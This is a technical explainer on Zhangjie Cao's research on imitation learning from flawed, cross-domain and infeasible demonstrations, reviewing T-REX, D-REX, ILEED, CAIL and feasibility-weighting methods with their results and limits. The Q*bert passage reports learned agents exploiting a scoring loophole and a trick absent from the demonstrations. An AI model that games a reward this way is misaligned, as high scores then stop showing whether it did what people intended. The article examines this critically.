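# Zhangjie Cao's research on imperfect demonstrations and what it implies for learning intended behavior

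## Flawed demonstrations and three ways to judge their quality

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot, or a program that controls one, learns a task from recorded examples called demonstrations. Each demonstration is a sequence of states, such as the positions of the robot's joints and of the objects around it, usually with the action the demonstrator took in each state. The demonstrator may be a person steering the robot by remote control or another machine. Most standard methods assume that the demonstrator is an expert, but people steering a robot arm with seven joints seldom are. Their recordings mix clean attempts with detours, fumbles and failures, and a learner that gives them all equal weight copies the mistakes too. It typically performs better than the worst demonstrator and worse than the best.

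Zhangjie Cao took up this problem in his 2022 Stanford dissertation, *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, which he wrote under the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh. His methods and the earlier alternatives are all meant to identify which demonstrations are worth copying.

### How imitation learning works

A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in every state. A reward function scores single steps, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of those scores, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best policy has the highest expected return. In reinforcement learning, the learner receives the reward and searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return. In imitation learning, some attempts are still better than others, but the learner isn't given their scores.

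The simplest method, behavior cloning, treats the demonstrations as right answers and trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Mixing data from demonstrators of different skill hurts this policy. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which, in the same state, one demonstrator takes a certain good action 80 percent of the time and another takes it 40 percent of the time. With equal amounts of data from both, the cloned policy takes it 60 percent of the time.

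Adversarial methods instead train two models against each other. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best known of these methods, GAIL. A discriminator D(s, a) estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator rather than the learner. The learner uses reinforcement learning to change its policy so that its own pairs get higher values of D. When the discriminator's best estimate is one half everywhere, the learner produces each state-action pair as often as the demonstrator does.

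Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a variant, AIRL, that also yields a reward function. Its discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s, a) − log π(a|s). Here f is the learned reward, and −log π(a|s) is a bonus for actions that the policy rarely takes. Neither method solves the problem of mixed demonstrations, because a policy that perfectly matches a mixture of good and bad behavior reproduces the bad behavior too.

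### Cao's three classes of imperfect demonstration

Cao divides imperfect demonstrations into three kinds by what is wrong with them. Suboptimal demonstrations come from the robot that will learn the task but earn less than the best possible return, as when an arm takes a needlessly long path to an object. Cross-domain demonstrations come from a different body whose behavior still corresponds to something the learner can do. One of his examples pairs a simulated four-legged "ant" robot with a five-legged one. Their joint angles don't correspond, but it is easy to tell whether the two ants are in the same place. Infeasible demonstrations also come from a different body, but the learner has no corresponding behavior. For example, a seven-joint arm can trace a curve through space that a three-joint arm confined to a plane can't follow.

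The three kinds of demonstration need different remedies. An infeasible demonstration may be flawless for the body that made it, so giving it a low score for skill would be wrong. For suboptimal demonstrations, Cao learns a confidence, a weight for how likely a piece of behavior is to belong to a good policy. For infeasible ones he learns a separate feasibility score, and for cross-domain ones he learns a translation between the two bodies.

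The dissertation draws on three papers from 2021 that acknowledge grant RFP2-000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on the risks of advanced AI. According to Wikipedia's article *Future of Life Institute*, a second round of grants in 2018 gave $2 million to ten researchers for work on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The label "RFP2" may refer to a second request for proposals, but that is a guess from the number. It is also unclear what this grant paid for, though Cao presents the work as robotics.

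Any method that sorts good demonstrations from bad needs some trusted information, which is assumed to be correct. 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, two methods that Cao builds on or competes with, rely on confidence labels for some of the data. The three methods below require less trusted information.

### T-REX

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) start from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, needs the ranking and the states, but not the demonstrator's actions. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior, looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. T-REX looks for a reward under which the better demonstrations score higher than the worse ones, so other behavior can score higher than even the best demonstration.

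A neural network assigns a reward to every state, and the sum over a trajectory τ is its predicted return, R(τ). For a pair in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ, the model converts the two predicted returns into a probability that τⱼ is the better one:

P = exp R(τⱼ) / (exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ))

Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, which is the sum of −log P over the ranked pairs. If the network predicts a return of 3 for the better trajectory and 1 for the worse, P is about 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If the two predictions were swapped, P would be 0.12 and the pair would add 2.13. Once the reward fits the ranking, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy that maximizes it.

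Twelve demonstrations yield only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on. Brown and colleagues therefore cut the demonstrations into short snippets, gave each snippet the rank of the demonstration it came from, and formed several thousand pairs of snippets. Some of these labels are wrong, since a bad demonstration can contain a good stretch.

The main test used eight Atari games, with twelve demonstrations for each. The demonstrations came from a partly trained game-playing program and were ranked by their true game scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In Breakout, it averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

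Those rankings were perfect, but people make mistakes, so Brown and colleagues also paid crowd workers to compare videos of the same demonstrations and took the majority of six votes on each pair. The labels agreed with the true scores between 59 and 88 percent of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. When the demonstrations were recordings of human novices, ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best one in three of five games. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, another maze game, where the best novice scored 2,600.

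T-REX's assumption that whatever separates bad attempts from middling ones also separates middling ones from excellent ones may be a bigger problem than errors in the ranking. Two of the results show how that assumption can fail. In Pong, the learned reward gave higher scores to long games that nobody clearly wins. With HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the worst nine demonstrations showed a robot that crawled. T-REX learned from the ranking that going farther is better, and it crawled much faster, covering a distance of 46.9 against 12.5 for the best of the nine. But it did not learn to run upright, because no demonstration showed that gait. A program trained on the true reward covered 199.

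### D-REX

Ranking demonstrations takes work, and old recordings often come without a ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, generate one automatically. Their method, D-REX, first clones the demonstrator and then adds increasing amounts of noise to the clone's actions. At noise level ε, the noisy policy takes the clone's action with probability 1 − ε and a uniformly random action with probability ε. For the Atari games, they ran it twenty times at each of five noise levels, from 0.02 to 1. D-REX ranks every run with less noise above every run with more, and uses this synthetic ranking as the input to T-REX.

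Everything hangs on the premise that more noise means worse behavior. The D-REX paper supports it with a simplified calculation, in which each state has one best action and the clone picks that action with the same probability β everywhere. With |A| possible actions, the expected share of wrong actions is then

(1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(|A| − 1)/|A|

With four actions and β = 0.6, the policy errs 40 percent of the time without noise, 57.5 percent at ε = 0.5, and 75 percent at ε = 1, which is chance. The error rate rises with ε only if β exceeds 1/|A|, meaning the clone already does better than chance. With β = 0.1, the error rate would fall from 90 to 75 percent as the noise grew, and D-REX would learn its ranking in reverse. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, arguing that in a pool that includes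 random or malicious demonstrations, disturbing one need not make it worse.

The premise held up well for demonstrations from partly trained programs, which do the task badly but don't work against it. Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on seven Atari games and two simulated robots, and it beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. On HalfCheetah, it reached a return of 973 from a single demonstration with a return of 188. The table lists Atari scores for D-REX and T-REX. The two methods used different demonstrations, so each score can be compared only with the demonstration next to it.

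| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

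The enormous scores in Q*bert deserve suspicion. D-REX found a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, and T-REX found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that appears in none of its demonstrations. Both strategies score very well, but the score doesn't show whether they are what a demonstrator had in mind.

The D-REX paper also gives a condition that guarantees a learner will outperform its demonstrator. If the learned reward is wrong by at most e in any state, the demonstrator's return must fall short of the best possible return by more than 2e/(1 − γ), plus a term for how much the learner's distribution of visited states differs from the best policy's. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the first part is 2 units of return. A bad demonstrator is therefore easier to beat than a good one, and small errors in the reward add up over a long task. The condition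 is sufficient but not necessary, and checking it requires knowing the true reward.

In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) accept that noise degrades behavior but object that D-REX uses only the ranking of runs by noise, which discards how much noisier one run is than another. They prove that, for three ranked trajectories, the D-REX loss pushes the middle one's return exactly halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0, 50 and 100 percent therefore lead to the same reward as levels of 0, 1 and 100 percent, even though a policy with 1 percent noise performs nearly as well as one with none.

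In ten simulated domains, Chen and colleagues found that performance falls along an S-shaped curve as noise increases, with the curve's position and steepness varying by task. Such curves fitted the measured returns with an average R² of 0.996, against 0.812 under D-REX's assumption. Their method first estimates the curve and then fits the reward to it. On the simulated ant, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.97 with the true one, compared with 0.62 for D-REX. This corrects the spacing between ranked trajectories, but the method still works only if noise worsens performance.

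### ILEED

The third method requires only a record of who gave each demonstration. Beliaev and colleagues, including Cao's supervisor Sadigh, call it ILEED. It jointly fits one best policy and an estimate of how closely each demonstrator follows it. Unlike T-REX and D-REX, which run the robot to optimize their learned rewards, ILEED doesn't need to run the robot during training.

The skill of demonstrator i in state s is a number ρᵢ(s) between 0 and 1. Two lists of numbers determine it: one describes how much each of several hidden abilities matters in that state, and the other how much of each ability the person has. The model multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Where the robot chooses among a fixed set of actions, the demonstrator then behaves as a blend of the best policy π and a blind guess:

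πᵢ(a|s) = ρᵢ(s) π(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|

Suppose there are four actions, the best policy always takes the same one, and the demonstrator's skill is 0.6. The demonstrator takes the best action with probability 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7, and each of the others with probability 0.1. For continuous actions, such as joint movements, lower skill widens the spread around the best policy's choices. ILEED adjusts the policy and all the skill levels together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

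In the worked case, a demonstrator who takes one action 70 percent of the time and the other three 10 percent each might have a skill of 0.6. But a perfect demonstrator would produce the same record if the best policy mixed its actions in those proportions. Demonstrations from a single state can't distinguish these possibilities, though those from several states together sometimes can. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best policy is recoverable if the model already has the right descriptions of the states and those descriptions overlap enough.

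Their example of the two demonstrators shows how the overlap helps. In a state with three possible actions, the demonstrators take the good action 80 and 40 percent of the time, which has two possible explanations. Either the best policy takes the good action 80 percent of the time and the demonstrators' skills are 1 and 1/7, or the best policy always takes it and their skills are 0.7 and 0.1. A second state requires the same ability and another one, and both demonstrators avoid one action there entirely. Random guessing would sometimes pick that action, so both must have full skill in that state. A third state shows that the first demonstrator is poor at the other ability, so this full skill must come from the ability the first state requires, which rules out a skill of 0.7. ILEED recovers the 80 percent policy, whereas behavior cloning learns to take the good action 60 percent of the time.

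The idea holds up in simulation when the errors are random. In one test on a small grid world with moving obstacles, nine of ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random and one was competent. Behavior cloning earned an average reward of 0.18, while ILEED earned 0.91. ILEED can learn from the one competent demonstrator because the others' random choices form no pattern that a different policy could explain.

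The results with human demonstrations are more modest. Six operators of differing skill steered a robot arm to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Beliaev and colleagues trained on seven combinations of recordings of their attempts. ILEED succeeded in 66.4 percent of attempts on average, against 61.6 percent for behavior cloning with a network that remembers recent states. ILEED gained about seven or eight points when the data came from just two operators of similar quality. Unexpectedly, it gained nothing when all six were pooled, where distinguishing skilled from unskilled operators should help most. With three runs per setting and spreads of several points, that may be chance, or the larger pool may have left less room for improvement. Either way, the results are weak evidence that estimating skill produced the improvement.

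This test also gave each operator a single skill number, because letting skill vary by state had brought no benefit. Varying it helped only in a simulated course of three rooms, where each of three demonstrators was expert in one room and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70 there, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for behavior cloning. With one skill number per demonstrator, ILEED's score fell to 0.19. When all three demonstrators were good in every room, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94.

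Beliaev and colleagues tested the skill estimates directly on chess endgames. They sorted online players into five groups by rating and withheld the ratings from the model. It recovered the right order, with estimates rising from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest. Chess players don't make mistakes by choosing moves at random, so the ordering can survive some departure from the model's assumptions. But the model can represent low skill only as randomness, which its designers list as a limitation. If all the demonstrators made the same mistake, the fitted policy would include it as skilled behavior.

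## Confidence weights learned from a few rankings

An observer might notice a mistake that all the demonstrators share. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) proposed two methods, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, that use an observer's judgment of part of the data. Wu and colleagues argue that judging a task takes less skill than doing it, since basketball fans can recognize good play without playing well. Zhang and colleagues, with Cao as equal first author, later replaced these judgments with a ranking of a few demonstrations.

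### 2IWIL and IC-GAIL

Wu and colleagues treat the recordings as a mixture in which a share α of the state-action pairs comes from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones. The confidence r of a pair is the probability that it came from the optimal policy, and the average confidence estimates α. Weighting each pair by r/α in training gives the data the same distribution as the optimal policy's behavior. With α = 0.25, a pair with confidence 1 gets a weight of 4 and a pair with confidence 0.1 gets a weight of 0.4.

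Labeling every pair would be expensive, so both methods also learn from unlabeled pairs. 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning) first trains a classifier to predict the missing confidences, then runs GAIL on the weighted data. Any errors in the predictions carry over into the policy. IC-GAIL avoids the classifier by comparing the full set of recordings with a mixture of the learner's behavior (share α) and bad behavior (share 1 − α). The bad behavior comes from the labeled pairs, weighted by 1 − r. Since it is the same in the recordings and the mixture, the two can match only if the learner behaves like the optimal policy.

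The tests used simulated robots. The data came in equal amounts from an optimal policy and two partly trained ones, and 20 percent of the pairs had confidence labels. Both methods did far better than GAIL without weights, though the gain was smaller for a two-legged walker. They also beat weighted GAIL trained only on the labeled pairs, so the unlabeled data helped. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but came close to the optimal policy in four tasks.

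The labels, however, came from a classifier trained in advance on the demonstrations, not from people. Both methods still performed well when Wu and colleagues added random noise to the classifier's scores for the simulated ant. The noise averaged zero, so the errors tended to cancel out. Human errors may not cancel out in this way, and Zhang and colleagues object that a cautious person may score the same demonstration lower than an optimistic person would.

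### How CAIL learns its weights

Zhang and colleagues' method, Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning (CAIL), needs only a ranking of some of the demonstrations, not a measure of how much better one is than another. It gives every state-action pair a weight β and learns the weights together with the policy.

The weights average 1, so they change each pair's share of the training data but not the total. Suppose there are 20 good pairs, each with a weight of 4, and 80 poor pairs, each with a weight of 0.25. The good pairs then have a total weight of 80 and the poor pairs 20, which still adds up to 100. Weighting has raised the share of good behavior in the training data from 20 to 80 percent.

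Training uses two losses. The inner loss is AIRL's ordinary imitation loss, computed on the weighted data. Since AIRL learns a reward function as well as a policy, the outer loss can measure how well that reward agrees with the ranking. For any two ranked demonstrations, the program totals the learned rewards along each one. If the better demonstration has the higher total, the loss is zero. Otherwise the loss is the difference between the totals, apart from a slight smoothing near zero. For instance, if the better demonstration totals 5 and the worse one totals 8, the loss is 3.

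Each round of training has three updates. Here θ stands for the parameters of the imitation model, and μ and ν are step sizes:

1. θ′ = θ − μ ∇L_in(θ, β)
2. β_new = β − ν ∇L_out(θ′)
3. θ_new = θ − μ ∇L_in(θ, β_new)

The first update uses the current weights to compute a trial model but leaves the actual model unchanged. The second changes the weights in the direction that would have made the trial model agree better with the ranking. The third updates the actual model using the new weights.

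The chain rule shows which pairs gain weight. If ℓᵢ is the imitation loss on pair i alone, and one ignores the rescaling that keeps the mean at 1, the second update adds this amount to the pair's weight:

νμ ∇L_out(θ′) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

A pair gains weight if learning from it moves the model in a direction that also improves the ranking. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, the outer loss has a gradient of −2, and two pairs have gradients of −1 and +1. With νμ = 0.1, the first pair's weight rises from 1 to 1.2 and the second's falls from 1 to 0.8.

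Because every pair has its own weight, CAIL can pick good stretches out of poor attempts. It can't supply behavior that no demonstration contains, so Cao lists the need for some useful data among its limitations. The demonstrator and the learner must also have the same dynamics, meaning that an action changes the state in the same way for both.

### What the theorems guarantee

Zhang and colleagues define the best weights as those that lead to the policy with the highest true return. Because the algorithm has no access to the true return, it minimizes the ranking loss instead. Many different rewards can put the ranked demonstrations in the right order, and the loss is zero for all of them. Once the loss reaches zero, the weights stop changing, even if they are not the best.

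The first of two convergence theorems states that the outer loss never rises. It assumes that the steps are small enough and that the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions, so a step that improves imitation also improves the ranking. The proof in the *Appendix of Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) handles gradients that don't align by skipping the model update. This keeps the loss from rising but doesn't guarantee progress, since the theorem would hold even if every update were skipped.

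According to the second theorem, the smallest squared gradient of the outer loss with respect to the weights shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T training steps. This guarantees the best weights only if the outer loss is convex in them, so that any local minimum is also a global one. That convexity isn't guaranteed when the model is a neural network.

The second theorem is also weaker than it looks, so the evidence for CAIL has to come from its experiments. The theorem sets the step size μ in proportion to 1/T, and the proof shows that the gradient can't exceed a constant times μ. As T grows, the gradient therefore goes to zero for any weights, good or bad, because the trial steps become too small for the weights to matter.

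### CAIL's experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested CAIL on four tasks. In Reacher, a simulated two-link arm moves its tip to a target, and in Ant, a four-legged robot runs forward as fast as it can. In the other two, a simulated arm and a real one pick up a bottle and carry it around an obstacle to a platform. Each task had 200 demonstrations, of which ten (5 percent) were ranked, giving 45 pairwise comparisons.

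For Reacher and Ant, the demonstrations came in equal parts from five policies, ranging from worse than random to optimal. For the two arms, the researchers designed the demonstrations by hand, which ranged from nearly optimal paths to collisions. The table gives the average returns from Cao's dissertation (higher is better) and the real arm's success rate over 100 trials. SSRR is Chen and colleagues' method, which fits a curve to the effect of noise.

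| Method | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm | Real-arm success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | −7.8 | 3,826 | −63 | −34 | 100% |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 | 3,474 | −121 | −52 | 83% |
| AIRL | −25.9 | 3,016 | −237 | −598 | 33% |
| IC-GAIL | −55.4 | 1,526 | −350 | −550 | 7% |
| GAIL | −60.9 | 998 | −528 | −533 | 20% |
| T-REX | −66.4 | −1,868 | −1,934 | −2,004 | 0% |
| SSRR | −70.0 | −105 | −2,078 | −2,154 | 0% |
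| D-REX | −78.1 | −2,468 | −1,817 | −1,538 | 0% |
| Best policy | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35 | −31 | not reported |

CAIL has the highest return in every task, but its advantage over 2IWIL could easily be chance on Ant (p = 0.14), and the evidence is only slightly stronger for the simulated arm (p = 0.10). Both methods succeeded in every trial with the arm, though 2IWIL took longer detours.

Zhang and colleagues report significant leads for CAIL on Reacher and the real arm. They name T-REX as the closest competitor on Reacher and AIRL as the closest on the real arm, but 2IWIL had the closest returns on both. Their conclusion probably still holds, because CAIL leads 2IWIL by 15 points on Reacher and 18 on the real arm, and the standard deviations for 2IWIL are about 4 and 7.

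CAIL's advantage was clearer when the researchers removed the optimal demonstrations from the Ant data. It again earned the highest return, this time significantly higher than 2IWIL's (p = 0.007). Plain AIRL improved at first and then fell back toward the average of the demonstrations. CAIL also learned to give higher weights, on average, to demonstrations from policies with higher true returns.

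The most surprising result is how few rankings CAIL needed. On Reacher, it earned −8.0 with two ranked demonstrations, which amount to a single comparison, and −7.8 with all 200 ranked. T-REX improved from −83.7 to −27.2 over the same range, though its results still varied widely between runs. CAIL only had to find the best policy already in the data, which may take much less information than learning a reward from scratch. But Reacher is the simplest of the four tasks, so a single comparison may not be enough elsewhere.

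### How fair the comparison is

The comparison with 2IWIL tested how well 2IWIL can use rankings, which it was not designed for. It needs confidence labels, so Zhang and colleagues labeled the best-ranked demonstration 1, the worst 0, and the others at even intervals in between. These labels average 0.5, so 2IWIL would estimate that half the data is optimal, when only a fifth was on Reacher and Ant.

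The resulting weights don't favor the best demonstrations enough. If two of ten ranked demonstrations come from the best policy, their labels are 1 and 0.89, and together they receive 38 percent of the total weight, when correct labels would give them all of it. This may explain why 2IWIL did little better than unweighted AIRL on Reacher, even though the researchers had rebuilt it on top of AIRL. Someone who has only rankings still has good reason to prefer CAIL, but the experiment doesn't show that CAIL would beat 2IWIL if 2IWIL had good confidence labels.

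Zhang and colleagues suggest that T-REX failed because it had too few rankings to learn a reward that holds up in unfamiliar states. That can't be the whole explanation, since T-REX had done well on most Atari games with hardly more rankings. It was also at a disadvantage because it learns only from ranked demonstrations, while CAIL imitates the unranked ones as well. T-REX is also designed to outperform the best demonstration, which is of little use when a fifth of the data is already optimal. D-REX and SSRR assume that noise makes behavior worse, and the worse-than-random demonstrations may have undermined that assumption.

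The rankings came from the true returns, so they contained no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of rankings but never their accuracy, which is a serious omission for a method that can work from one comparison. If that comparison were backwards, the second update would add weight to whatever made the learned reward rank the worse demonstration higher. Such errors are common in practice, as in the crowd workers' comparisons for T-REX.

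### Borrowing confidence from another robot

Sometimes nobody has judged any of the learner's demonstrations, but labels exist for a different robot that does the same task. Cao's adversarial confidence transfer uses those labels. One network first learns from the other robot's labeled data to turn each state-action pair into a list of features and predict confidence from them. A second network then learns to turn the learner's pairs into features that a discriminator can't distinguish from the first robot's. The discriminator also compares short sequences, which helps match steps from the same stage of the task. The original predictor can then use the second network's features to score the learner's demonstrations.

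Cao transferred confidence from a four-legged simulated ant to a five-legged one, using 200 demonstrations, only one of which came from the optimal policy. The resulting policy had a return of 1,556. Training with the true confidence scores gave 1,623, and training without weights gave 508. The transfer works best when both robots' data contain a similar mix of good and bad behavior. When Cao replaced some of the first robot's better demonstrations with random ones, the return fell to 1,346.

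In a test with a real robot arm, people demonstrated the task by moving the arm by hand to place a cube on a shelf. They produced the labeled data by steering a simulated copy of the arm with a mouse. Weighting the demonstrations by the transferred scores significantly improved the success rate. But the data contained exactly five collisions with each obstacle, so people probably caused them on purpose, and accidental mistakes may be harder to recognize.

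### Selecting demonstrations by their effect on the policy

CAIL weights a demonstration by its effect on the trained model. Several newer methods select robot data on the same principle but differ in the evidence they use. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses the outcomes of the robot's own attempts. It trains a policy on all the demonstrations by behavior cloning, runs it several times, and records each run as a success (+1) or a failure (−1).

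For each demonstration, CUPID then estimates how giving it slightly more weight would change the probability of the actions the robot took in those runs. It uses influence functions, which approximate the effect of a training example without retraining the model. A demonstration scores higher if it makes the actions in successful runs more likely, and lower if it makes the actions in failed runs more likely. On RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, policies trained on less than a third of the data reached state-of-the-art performance. In the formal setup, every demonstration completes the task, so CUPID can find harmful demonstrations that a check for success would miss.

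*Quality over Quantity* (2026) also uses influence functions, but relies on a small set of demonstrations of the desired behavior instead of test runs. Its method, QoQ, raised success rates on real robots by up to 30 percent compared with methods that select data by the similarity of states and actions.

*Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) introduced PICKER, which chooses data without test runs or extra training. PICKER starts with a pretrained policy and a few trusted demonstrations of a new task, and looks for useful recordings of other tasks. For each recorded action, it computes the policy's error, the difference between the demonstrated action and the predicted one. A recording scores high if the policy makes similar errors in similar states on the trusted demonstrations, because training on the recording should then correct the errors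 in both. The score approximates the same kind of gradient product that sets CAIL's weights.

Jeong and colleagues tested PICKER on ten target tasks from LIBERO-100, a simulated benchmark, with five trusted demonstrations per task. Using Octo-Small, a small pretrained policy, PICKER selected 450 of 4,500 recordings and reached a success rate of 35.3 percent, compared with 30.9 percent for random selection and 33.4 percent for RoboDrop, the best competing method. PICKER's lead over RoboDrop is about as large as the variation between runs. Its advantage in speed is clearer, since it took about 2 minutes per task to choose the data, compared with 20 for RoboDrop.

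QoQ reached only 29.8 percent in the same test, slightly less than random selection. Here it had to find useful recordings of other tasks, whereas its earlier results included removing failed attempts from the data, so this score doesn't refute them. PICKER measures every error against the five trusted demonstrations, so if they share a mistake, it will favor recordings that reinforce that mistake.

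## Filtering demonstrations that the robot cannot copy

A high confidence weight doesn't guarantee that the robot can copy the demonstration. In Cao's main illustration, an arm must put a book on the empty part of a shelf without hitting the books already there. Most of the demonstrations came from a seven-joint arm, which sometimes goes over the shelf and sometimes curves around the stack of books. The learner, a three-joint arm confined to a plane, can copy the paths over the top. If it tries to follow a path around the stack, it stays as close as its joints allow and may hit the books.

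Cao developed two methods that score each demonstration for feasibility and train more on those that score high. Both imitate only the sequence of states and ignore the recorded actions, since the learner cannot use a command for a joint it lacks.

### Replaying demonstrations on the learner's body

In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, Cao and Sadigh (2021) test whether a robot can reproduce a demonstration by having it try in simulation. They first let the robot move at random and train a neural network on the results. This network, called an inverse dynamics model, takes two successive states and predicts the action that leads from one to the other. If no action does, the network should output the one that comes closest.

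The robot then starts from the first state of the demonstration. At each step, the model chooses an action to take the robot from its actual state to the next demonstrated one. The average distance F between the replayed and demonstrated states determines the feasibility score. The score is 1 if F is below a threshold d_min and 0 if it is above d_max. In between, it is

w_f = 1 − (F − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

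With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, an average deviation of 0.2 gives a score of 0.75. The lower threshold allows for small model errors, which add up over a replay and affect even feasible trajectories.

The data also included clumsy attempts by the learner's own body, so Cao and Sadigh added an optimality score. They couldn't use the return alone, because a car that starts next to its goal earns more than one that starts far away, even if both drive perfectly. Instead, they compare each demonstration's return η with η*, the best return among feasible demonstrations that start nearby:

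w_o = exp(−(η − η*)² / 2σ²)

With σ = 50, a demonstration that falls 50 short of the best scores 0.61, and one that falls 150 short scores 0.01. The product of w_f and w_o determines how often training uses the demonstration.

Cao and Sadigh point out that this comparison can mislead when an obstacle lies between two nearby starting points, because one may have a much longer path to the goal. It can also mislead when a feasible demonstration has no neighbors, because the formula then compares the demonstration only with itself and gives it a perfect optimality score, however poor it is.

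The optimality score also requires a trusted return for every trajectory, which is much stronger information than the few rankings CAIL uses. Cao and Sadigh stress that they need only the returns, not the reward function. But Cao concedes in his dissertation that supplying those returns requires a well-defined reward function, which many tasks don't have.

Much of the improvement in the experiments came from the optimality score, which is based on the demonstrations' returns. One task used Swimmer, a simulated robot with three links that moves forward by bending its two joints. Only 1 percent of the 1,000 demonstrations were optimal and came from the learner's body. The rest were split evenly between poor attempts by the same body and optimal demonstrations by a different one. When the learner's back joint was locked, the combined score led to a return of 122, compared with 63 for the optimality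 score alone, 24 for feasibility alone and 20 without weights. Feasibility alone helped little because poor attempts by the learner's own body are still feasible. It helped more once the optimality score had given those attempts low weights.

### Training a policy to track the demonstrations

An accurate inverse dynamics model is hard to learn from random movement, which seldom covers every situation a robot may meet. In *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021) replace the model with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They call the training problem a feasibility MDP. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard formal description of a task in terms of states, actions and rewards.

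The robot starts where a demonstration starts. At each step, it receives a penalty equal to the distance d between its own state and the demonstrated state at that moment, so the best policy follows the demonstration as closely as the robot's body allows. The discounted sum of these penalties is the tracking reward R, which an exponential turns into a weight:

R = −Σ γᵗ d(sₜ, sₜᵈ)

w = exp((R − C) / σ)

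Here sₜ is the robot's state at step t and sₜᵈ is the demonstrated state. With C = 0 and σ = 2, tracking rewards of 0, −2 and −10 give weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.007. Suppose there are 100 demonstrations with a reward of 0 and 1,000 of the same length with a reward of −10. These weights would raise the feasible demonstrations' share of the training samples from 9 percent to 94 percent.

Cao and colleagues usually set C to the best tracking reward in the data, so that the highest weight is 1. But training draws samples in proportion to the weights, so C cancels out and only the differences between demonstrations matter. If the robot can't copy any of the demonstrations, the ones it comes closest to copying still dominate its training.

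This method needs no returns and adds little computation. In the simulated tasks, learning to track took about 500,000 steps, compared with 70 million for the imitation learning that followed. But the method gives a high weight to anything the robot can reproduce, including clumsy demonstrations, so it relies on every demonstrator being good at the task. That was true in these experiments, where each demonstration was optimal for the body that made it.

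### How well the filter worked

In the new Swimmer test, the learner could bend its back joint by only 10 degrees. Two similar bodies, with limits of 12 and 20 degrees, supplied 50 demonstrations each, and two dissimilar bodies, with limits of 100 degrees, supplied 500 each. The other tasks varied the friction of the feet (Walker2d), the force in the legs (HalfCheetah) or gravity (Hopper). Cao and colleagues chose the mixtures so that imitating every demonstration would fail.

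The table gives average returns and standard deviations, and its last column gives the average return of the demonstrations. The SAIL method follows demonstrated states more strictly than GAIL does.

| Task | GAIL | SAIL | Inverse dynamics score | Feasibility MDP | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 31 ± 24 | −3 ± 28 | 48 ± 39 | 74 ± 20 | 106 ± 3 |
| Walker2d | 261 ± 6 | 19 ± 30 | 227 ± 24 | 3,144 ± 24 | 3,098 ± 118 |
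| HalfCheetah | 2,444 ± 441 | −603 ± 390 | 2,594 ± 509 | 2,831 ± 293 | 3,229 ± 170 |
| Hopper | 3,010 ± 362 | −7 ± 11 | 1,916 ± 750 | 3,330 ± 115 | 3,460 ± 87 |

The clearest result is on Walker2d, where the feasibility MDP matched the demonstrators and the other methods barely learned the task. Its lead on Hopper is also significant (p = 0.026), but its leads over the earlier feasibility score on Swimmer (p = 0.116) and HalfCheetah (p = 0.188) could be chance. SAIL came last in every task, probably because following the demonstrations more strictly does more harm when the robot cannot copy most of them.

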